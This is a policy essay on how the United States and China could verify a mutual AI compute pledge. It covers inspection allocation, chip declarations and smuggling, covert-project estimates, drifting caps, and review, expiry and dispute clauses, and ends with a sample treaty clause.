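Once both governments have declared their chips, someone has to check the declarations. Applying the same inspection rule to both countries would open far more American sites than Chinese ones to inspectors, because roughly 75% of the world's AI compute is in the United States, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. If the United States had 14 million H100-equivalents and China had 2 million, all in data centres of 100,000 each, the United States would have 140 sites and China would have 20.

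| Inspection rule | Visits in the United States | Visits in China |
|---|---|---|
| Every site once a year | 140 | 20 |
| 20 visits to each country | 20, or one site in seven | 20, or every site |
| 40 visits, divided by compute | 35, or one site in four | 5, or one site in four |

If inspectors visit every site, American companies would have to admit Chinese inspectors seven times as often as Chinese companies admit Americans. Equal numbers of visits would leave six out of seven American sites unchecked, giving Beijing little reason to trust the result. Allocating visits in proportion to compute would give every site the same chance of a visit, but American companies would still receive seven times as many visits as Chinese companies.

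*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a hypothetical arrangement that is almost one-sided. An American company working with the US government builds an AI system that can do nearly all remote work, and the United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips. China fears that the Americans will use the system to reach superintelligence, and threatens war. To avoid war, the two governments agree that China may verify that American development is moving slowly. Inspectors do most of their monitoring in the United States because China has so few chips.

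In one version of the story, China also gets the previous generation of American models or a share of the economic gains. The United States would then provide both the access and the benefits in return for peace. Without a threat of war, American negotiators would probably want to count each extra inspection as a concession and ask for something in exchange.

### When proof of compliance exposes secrets

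The burden of inspections depends on how much each visit reveals as well as on the number of visits. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that inspections must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting country would rather exploit what it learns than keep the agreement. Sometimes no level of openness meets both conditions, and the two countries cannot reach a deal even if both would benefit from one.

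In Gan's game, for example, a country no longer benefits from cheating once inspectors have a 32% chance of detecting it in time. Suppose Beijing could safely accept at most a 25% chance of detection, because more thorough inspections would expose its military computing. No inspection system would then satisfy both sides. If a better design raised Beijing's limit to 45%, any system with a detection chance between 32% and 45% would work.

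Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors after the Gulf War even though it had suspended its programmes by 1996. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors needed to enter them. But he also lived there, the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had already penetrated inspection teams. Senior American officials took his refusals to let inspectors in as evidence that he was hiding weapons.

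The United States and the Soviet Union solved a similar problem in the 1980s, when they negotiated a ban on intermediate-range missiles. The Americans first proposed anytime, anywhere inspections, then realised they could not accept Soviet inspectors in their own factories on those terms. They later proposed intrusive inspections at only one production site. As missiles left the site, a sensor would identify banned ones without revealing the technical details of permitted ones.

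Coe and Vaynman expect the same inspection to harm a closed state more than an open one. In an open state, a free press has already reported much of what inspectors might learn, and the inspected sites may belong to civilian companies that play no part in the country's security. By that reasoning, five visits to China could reveal more new information than five visits to the United States, though probably not more than 35 visits to the United States would. Inspections of American sites could still expose secrets. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that one cluster may serve commercial customers, intelligence analysts and military programmes. A rival could learn from its records how quickly the country can mobilise its compute and where the bottlenecks are.

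Governments will have to decide how much checking is enough, because better technology will not settle the question. In early 1963, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while Washington wanted seven. Daley regards both numbers as political judgements about how much doubt each government could tolerate. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that required inspections. AI negotiators would also have to decide the smallest secret training run inspectors must be able to find, and how soon they must find it. Opponents of a pledge could treat every conceivable way to cheat as proof that nobody can verify it.

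Daley recommends designing each check to separate evidence of compliance from other information, and letting the inspected country confirm what inspectors collected and kept. He doesn't think this would remove the problem, since a rival can combine even a narrow report with satellite images, hiring records and data on power use.

### What each check can find

So far, the United States and China have only a dialogue and a planned channel for incident alerts. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported in mid-November that public statements did not say who would staff the channel or what either government should do after an alert. Both countries have domestic arrangements for reporting and audits, but a United Nations brief (2025) warns that self-reporting cannot replace outside verification.

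**Chip declarations** are the natural place to start because few factories can make advanced chips. According to the United Nations brief, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. Its records could confirm most of an American declaration. They would be less useful for chips that China makes itself, and they could not show where smuggled TSMC chips had gone.

Procurement and trade records show only a small part of this smuggling. C4ADS (2026), an American group that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million, which would contain around 430 chips at the 2025 H100 price of about $31,000 each. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses indictments and press investigations to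 count nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

Ilie (2026), in *Cu mai mulți ani înainte de scandalul de spionaj de la Nvidia*, relays a press report that China's spy agency has run a secret campaign to help companies obtain advanced chips. If the report is accurate, a complete Chinese declaration would expose both the campaign and the companies it helped.

**Data-centre inspections** could begin immediately if both governments agreed. Inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. They could do this only at sites they knew about. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a cluster of 5,000 H100 chips needs about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, and think a state could hide a cluster that size. Twenty of these clusters, linked together, would have 100,000 chips. Even if splitting a training run across them raised its cost by 30%, a government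 could afford it.

Scher and Thiergart would track each chip from the factory onwards. A chip could report its location by exchanging signals with servers in known places, because the delay would set a maximum distance between the chip and each server. But anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could make another device answer in its place. Older chips would need an additional processor to report their location.

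**Records of chip use** are meant to show what the declared chips have been doing. The operator lists every job, and inspectors check whether the unexplained time is enough for a forbidden run. Suppose the records account for 95% of the time, and the chips ran at 40% of full speed during the rest. At Colossus 2, the unexplained 5% could hide 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP a month, enough to exceed a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 17 months. At Horinger, it could hide only 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP a month. The American operator would have to keep more complete records to offer the same assurance.

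Inspectors also need to know whether the records are true. They could repeat a sample of the declared jobs in a data centre that both countries trust, but no such data centre exists. Another approach is to limit the connections between chips so that the chips are inefficient for large training runs. For example, an operator could link 128 chips closely but give the group only a slow connection to the outside. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could do this with small changes to existing equipment. Most of the other technical checks they describe need years of research first. A list of further work on *Plan A* likewise includes equipment that restricts chips to running finished models, audits that protect private data, and lie detectors.

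**Interviews and whistleblowers** could reveal projects that inspectors do not know about. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with a ban on certain AI research. Scher considers whistleblower programmes, interviews, ordinary intelligence work and signed statements from several employees the easiest to start. America's financial regulator pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests offering asylum to AI whistleblowers and their families.

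Relying on whistleblowers would probably work less well in China. An engineer in California can take a complaint to a reporter or a court, while one in Hangzhou might have to leave the country first. Either government might treat a reward from the other as payment for spying. Inspectors could interview researchers with an official from the researchers' own country present. This would protect the researchers from misconduct by the inspectors but might also discourage them from speaking.

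| Check | What it can find | Where it works less well | Available now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip declarations | Totals that conflict with factory and sales records | China, because of smuggling and domestic production | Yes, but neither side has agreed to them |
| Visits and cameras | Missing or extra chips at known sites | The United States has more sites, and China may have more to hide at each | Yes, but neither side has agreed to them |
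| Records of chip use | Forbidden training on declared chips | The United States, which has more computing to explain | Partly |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Hidden sites and research | China, where speaking out is riskier | Yes, within some countries |
| Satellites and spying | Large sites, unusual purchases and hiring | China, which publishes less | Yes |

A ban on research would be harder to verify than a cap on training runs. Scher cites a finding that developers needed the computing power of fewer than eight H100 chips to create about half of the new methods in Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3. No known check could reliably find every cluster that small. Checks could still help, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, and testing them properly takes more chips. Scher also guesses that criminal penalties would reduce the banned research to 1–10%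 of its former level.

Whistleblowers will become less useful as AI takes over more research. A secret project now needs both chips and skilled people, any of whom might talk. Once AI can do the research alone, it will mainly need chips. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest part of the problem, and warns that governments could misuse intrusive checks to suppress dissent or legitimate research.

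### How large a hidden project could be

In one branch of the AI Futures Project's Plan A, China has a covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25% of the world's total of about 200 million at the start of 2029. Around half of the world's compute in the scenario goes to AI research, so a covert project that used all its chips for research would have about 0.5% as much research compute as everyone else combined.

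Some readers asked why such a project would need more than ten years to do work that open developers could finish in one. The square-root rule in Gan's model gives a similar estimate. With 1/200 of the research compute, the project would advance at about 1/14 of the speed, so work that takes open developers one year would take the project about 14 years.

China might be able to hide more. The AI Futures Project estimates that if China started a year before the deal, it could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. Out of a world total of 200 million H100-equivalents, that would be 200,000 to 2.8 million. Even at the upper end, a covert project would need about six years to do a year of work. The group is unsure about these estimates, and its members had different intuitions about them. Published research could also speed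 up a covert project, which is one reason Plan A relies on more hardware instead of better methods.

The same hidden stock of chips would be a much larger share of China's declared total than of America's, because China has fewer chips. For 2029, the table uses Plan A's pre-deal shares of 80% for the United States and 8% for China.

| Declared stock | Total | Size of a hidden 500,000 compared with the total |
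|---|---|---|
| China, present estimate | 2 million | 25% |
| United States, present estimate | 14 million | 3.6% |
| China, Plan A in 2029 | 16 million | 3.1% |
| United States, Plan A in 2029 | 160 million | 0.3% |

Suppose a declaration passes if the inspectors' count comes within 5% of it. On the present estimates, the margin of error is 700,000 H100-equivalents in the United States and 100,000 in China. The United States could hide the entire secret project within its margin, but China would have to conceal most of it some other way. China could ask for the same absolute margin in both countries. A margin of 100,000 would be 5% of China's stock but only 0.7% of America's, so American companies would have to keep a much more accurate count.

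Although the United States has more places to hide chips, China has more to gain from hiding a given number. A project of 500,000 chips would increase China's compute by a quarter, a much larger percentage than the same project would add to America's. This gives the United States its own reason to worry about hidden chips.

### How equal terms drift apart

Terms that seemed equal at the start can become unequal even if both governments comply. Suppose they cap training runs at 10²⁷ FLOP, and better methods continue to cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. After one year, a run at the cap would produce a model that would have taken 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP at the start. After five years, it would produce a model that would have taken 243 times the cap at the start.

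The parties could preserve the original restraint by dividing the cap by three each year, but the cap would then come to restrain China as well as the United States. At first it would restrain Colossus 2 but not Horinger. After about 15 months, the cap would fall to Horinger's present capacity and begin to restrain that site too, even if Huawei had added no chips there.

The balance under a limit on chip stocks can drift in a similar way. Suppose poor software limits a Chinese cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents to the useful work of 60,000. If better software raises this to 90,000, the cluster does 50% more work while the official count stays the same. If the pledge let both countries add whatever chips they could make or buy, gains in chip output would change the balance more visibly. A longer pledge also becomes harder to police if chips accumulate, because there is less time to respond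 to a violation.

Changes in how companies release models can make a concession worthless. If China agrees to make its developers wait before publishing model weights, the delay restricts them much less once they keep their best models closed anyway. If American companies begin publishing theirs, a rule for both countries could end up mainly restricting American companies. Open-weight models can also help a country outside the pledge catch up without a large training run of its own.

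A limit on training would miss some improvements. Daley notes that reasoning models can gain new capabilities when they use more compute to answer a question, without any new training. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement raised a more extreme case, in which both governments learn of a very efficient new method but keep it from everyone else. Each could run it on hidden chips, so even an accurate count of declared chips would not reassure either government.

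### Review dates, automatic adjustment and expiry

Finke surveyed how eight earlier agreements, or pairs of related ones, could end. None specified when its purpose would be complete. They mainly set how long they would last and how a country could leave.

| Agreement | Duration | Notice before leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | About 14 years, then until a party gave notice | 2 years |
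| START, on American and Soviet nuclear weapons (1991) | 15 years, with five-year extensions | 6 months |
| New START, between the United States and Russia (2010) | 10 years, with an extension of up to five | 3 months |
| Paris Agreement on climate change (2015) | No end date, but no withdrawal in the first three years | 1 year |

The right to leave a treaty has reassured members but has also caused trouble. North Korea withdrew from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, but many members do not recognise its withdrawal. Russia suspended its participation in New START before the treaty expired and accused the United States of breaking it.

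For a limit on training compute, Finke recommends a five-year term. During that time, a new organisation would propose the conditions under which the parties could safely raise the limit. If the parties could not agree, they could extend the pledge for two years or end it. A country could leave early after extraordinary events with four months' notice, which is shorter than about 70% of the notice periods in a study of 86 agreements.

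Finke bases the four months on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. If a country outside the agreement starts building one large enough to reach the limit, he wants the members to be able to leave in time to stay ahead. He would not include a withdrawal clause if no outside country could develop frontier AI.

Under a pledge between the United States and China, each country would worry mainly about the other, which already has large data centres and could start a forbidden run on the day its notice period ended. The notice period would still be useful if inspectors stayed until the end and the other country could use the time to prepare. But at the recent growth rate, the world's compute increases by about half in four months, so both countries should also keep their limits on chips until the notice expires.

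Five years seems too long for a fixed cap, given how quickly methods improve. The parties could review the terms on set dates, adjust them automatically or let the pledge expire.

Fixed review dates let the parties consider new evidence. But if they disagree, the old terms continue, so the side that has benefited from any drift away from equivalence has a reason to make the review fail.

**Automatic adjustment** does not require a new agreement each time. The parties could reduce the cap to a third of its original level over a year by lowering it about 24% each quarter. However, they could choose the wrong rate. If methods improve only twofold in that year, a run at the new cap would be two thirds the effective size of a run at the original cap. If methods improve fourfold, it would be a third larger.

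**Expiry** is easy to verify and prevents bad terms from lasting indefinitely. But it gives each country a veto over renewal, and the threat of expiry gives more leverage to the country that is readier to race, currently the United States. Finke also warns that developers could spend the last months before expiry preparing to expand and lobbying their governments not to renew.

These methods would work better together. Automatic cuts could account for steady progress in algorithms, quarterly reviews could correct the rate, and an expiry date after one year could make both governments decide whether the exchange was still worthwhile. Finke considered other conditions for relaxing a limit, such as a period without AI accidents or experts judging that the danger had fallen. Neither condition should change the terms automatically, because a country that wanted to keep the limit could deliberately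 cause an accident, and experts might disagree about the danger.

The inspection methods would need revising too. Daley suggests that both sides test possible checks before they fix their negotiating positions, to see what each check can detect and what sensitive information it would expose. Scientists spent two decades on similar work for the nuclear test ban treaty. Daley thinks AI would need short cycles of testing, with revisions as the parties learned.

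### Deciding disputes before anyone leaves

Reviews have limited use if the parties cannot settle their disagreements. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A describes in detail how each country could destroy the other's compute, but not how they would settle a dispute before doing so.

In the critic's example from the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that can keep learning while people use it. Chinese regulators think the work is safe, but American regulators want to ban it. The US president calls Xi, and the two leaders bargain and threaten each other until Xi agrees to a ban that binds both countries. The critic asks whether, without dispute procedures, the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis," and contrasts this with the World Trade Organization, whose procedures are supposed to produce different results than raw power would.

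One of Plan A's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal. He argued that even without one, open research and each country's ability to destroy the other's compute would significantly improve on the present situation. The critic answered that the missing procedure would make governments less willing to sign, because they would be accepting a definite danger from their greatest rival in exchange for protection against an uncertain danger from AI.

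The author's reply reasonably defends the plan as an outcome but doesn't solve the problem of how to reach it. The critic also acknowledges that a procedure would be hard to design. A rule that suited the United States would tend not to suit China, and neither would want to give other countries the deciding vote.

A smaller pledge could begin with a rule on whether disputed work continues while the parties argue. If it continues, an objection has no immediate effect, but if it must stop, either country could paralyse the other by objecting to everything. The parties could let each country halt the other's disputed work for 30 days, up to three times a year, while a joint panel examines the evidence. If the panel could not agree, the work could resume, and the country that objected could give notice that it was leaving the pledge.

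### A sample review clause

The following clause assumes a cap on training runs and a ceiling on each country's chip stock. Its numbers are illustrative.

> The parties will review these limits every three months. The cap on training runs will fall by 24% each quarter unless both parties agree on a different figure. Either party may call a special review when a sign listed in the annex appears, and the review must begin within ten days. Up to three times a year, either party may require the other to stop disputed work for 30 days while a joint panel examines it. This pledge expires after 12 months unless both parties renew it in writing. A party may leave earlier with four months' notice, but it must observe all limits and admit inspectors until the notice expires.

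After the eighth month, a notice of withdrawal would run beyond the pledge's expiry, so leaving early would no longer make a difference. The parties should therefore start negotiating the renewal before then. The annex might contain these signs:

| Sign | Threshold for a special review | Who would probably ask for it |
|---|---|---|
| The balance of compute changes | The ratio moves from 7:1 to below 5:1 or above 9:1 | The United States if it falls, China if it rises |
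| Methods improve faster than expected | A new method halves the compute needed for an agreed test | The side without the method |
| Open-weight models catch up | One passes a test of the abilities the pledge was meant to limit | Either |
| Inspectors find unexplained chips | More than 100,000 H100-equivalents | The side that did not own them |
| An outside country catches up | It builds a cluster that could exceed the original cap in 90 days, about 325,000 H100-equivalents | Either |
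| Inspections fail | A site refuses entry, or its cameras stop for more than a week | The inspecting side |

The threshold of 100,000 unexplained chips is a fifth of the number in Plan A's example of a covert project, so it would allow a review before a hidden stock grew that large. A sudden improvement in methods would be harder to notice, because a company could keep it secret. Inspectors might see only that the company's models had improved more than its declared compute could explain.

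A government could also cause some of these signs itself. Washington, for instance, could push the ratio above 9:1 by enforcing its chip controls more strictly, then use the special review to demand new terms. The annex should therefore let a country ask for relief only from changes it did not cause.
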